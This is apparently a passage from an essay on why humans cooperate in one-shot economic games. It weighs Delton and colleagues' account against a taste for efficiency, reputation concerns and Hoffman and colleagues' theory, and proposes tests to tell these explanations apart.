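A preference for the largest total should not depend on who is watching. In Engelmann and Strobel's survey, people who simply divided money gave about half as much under double-blind procedures, in which not even the experimenter knows who gave what. When they had also earned the money by answering quiz questions, between 92% and 97% gave nothing. These findings favour Delton and colleagues' account over a fixed taste for efficiency. But people may also give because they want others to think well of them, and Engelmann and Strobel suggest that some people may doubt that the recipient exists under double-blind procedures.

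Delton and colleagues' theory explains less about choices that affect only other people. In the treatment where the chooser always got 4 marks, no choice involved a sacrifice, and the recipients didn't know who had chosen for them. Yet choices followed clear patterns, which suggests that people care about outcomes for their own sake. The patterns also differed between groups, so there is no single human preference for evolution to explain.

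Studying how people's choices change with experience might distinguish the two explanations, but the existing evidence fits both. In the repeated-game experiments described earlier, cooperation fell with practice when another round was unlikely. This could happen because people unlearn habits from everyday life, or because conditional cooperators discover that many partners defect. A better test would follow second movers through many one-shot games with strangers and record how they respond to cooperation, when they need not guess the partner's move. A preference would be the better explanation if they kept returning cooperation, and habit if they stopped.

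Hoffman and colleagues' theory, unlike Delton and colleagues', predicts that if people unexpectedly meet a partner again, they should reward that partner more for having cooperated when repayment seemed impossible. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did cooperate more with such partners. That result could also arise if some people are more generous than others and their partners try to identify the generous ones.

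### Why a preference does not reveal its origin

Even if experiments established that people want to cooperate in one-shot games, they would not show that this desire evolved through selection on preferences in one-shot games. In Delton and colleagues' first set of simulations, agents cooperate while believing that they won't meet again. An economist who observed their choices and beliefs would conclude that they prefer to cooperate, and in a sense they do. But this preference evolved without agents seeing each other's preferences, because many of their encounters were in fact repeated.

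Assortment can lead to the same choices, and so can visible preferences if players cooperate with their own type. The experiments measure how much weight people put on payoffs, which can't show which of these histories led to the choices. Teaching and choice of profession may also change what people want within a lifetime, as the results for economics students suggest.

To find the origin of one-shot cooperation, we have to test the conditions that each explanation requires. If visible preferences produced cooperation, people should be able to tell before a one-shot game which strangers will cooperate, and should treat them differently. Assortment requires that people with similar values met often enough. The explanation based on uncertainty about repetition depends on how many encounters were one-shot. Delton and colleagues suspect that only about 1% were among our hunter-gatherer ancestors.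 If so, selection in one-shot encounters was weak compared with selection in repeated ones.
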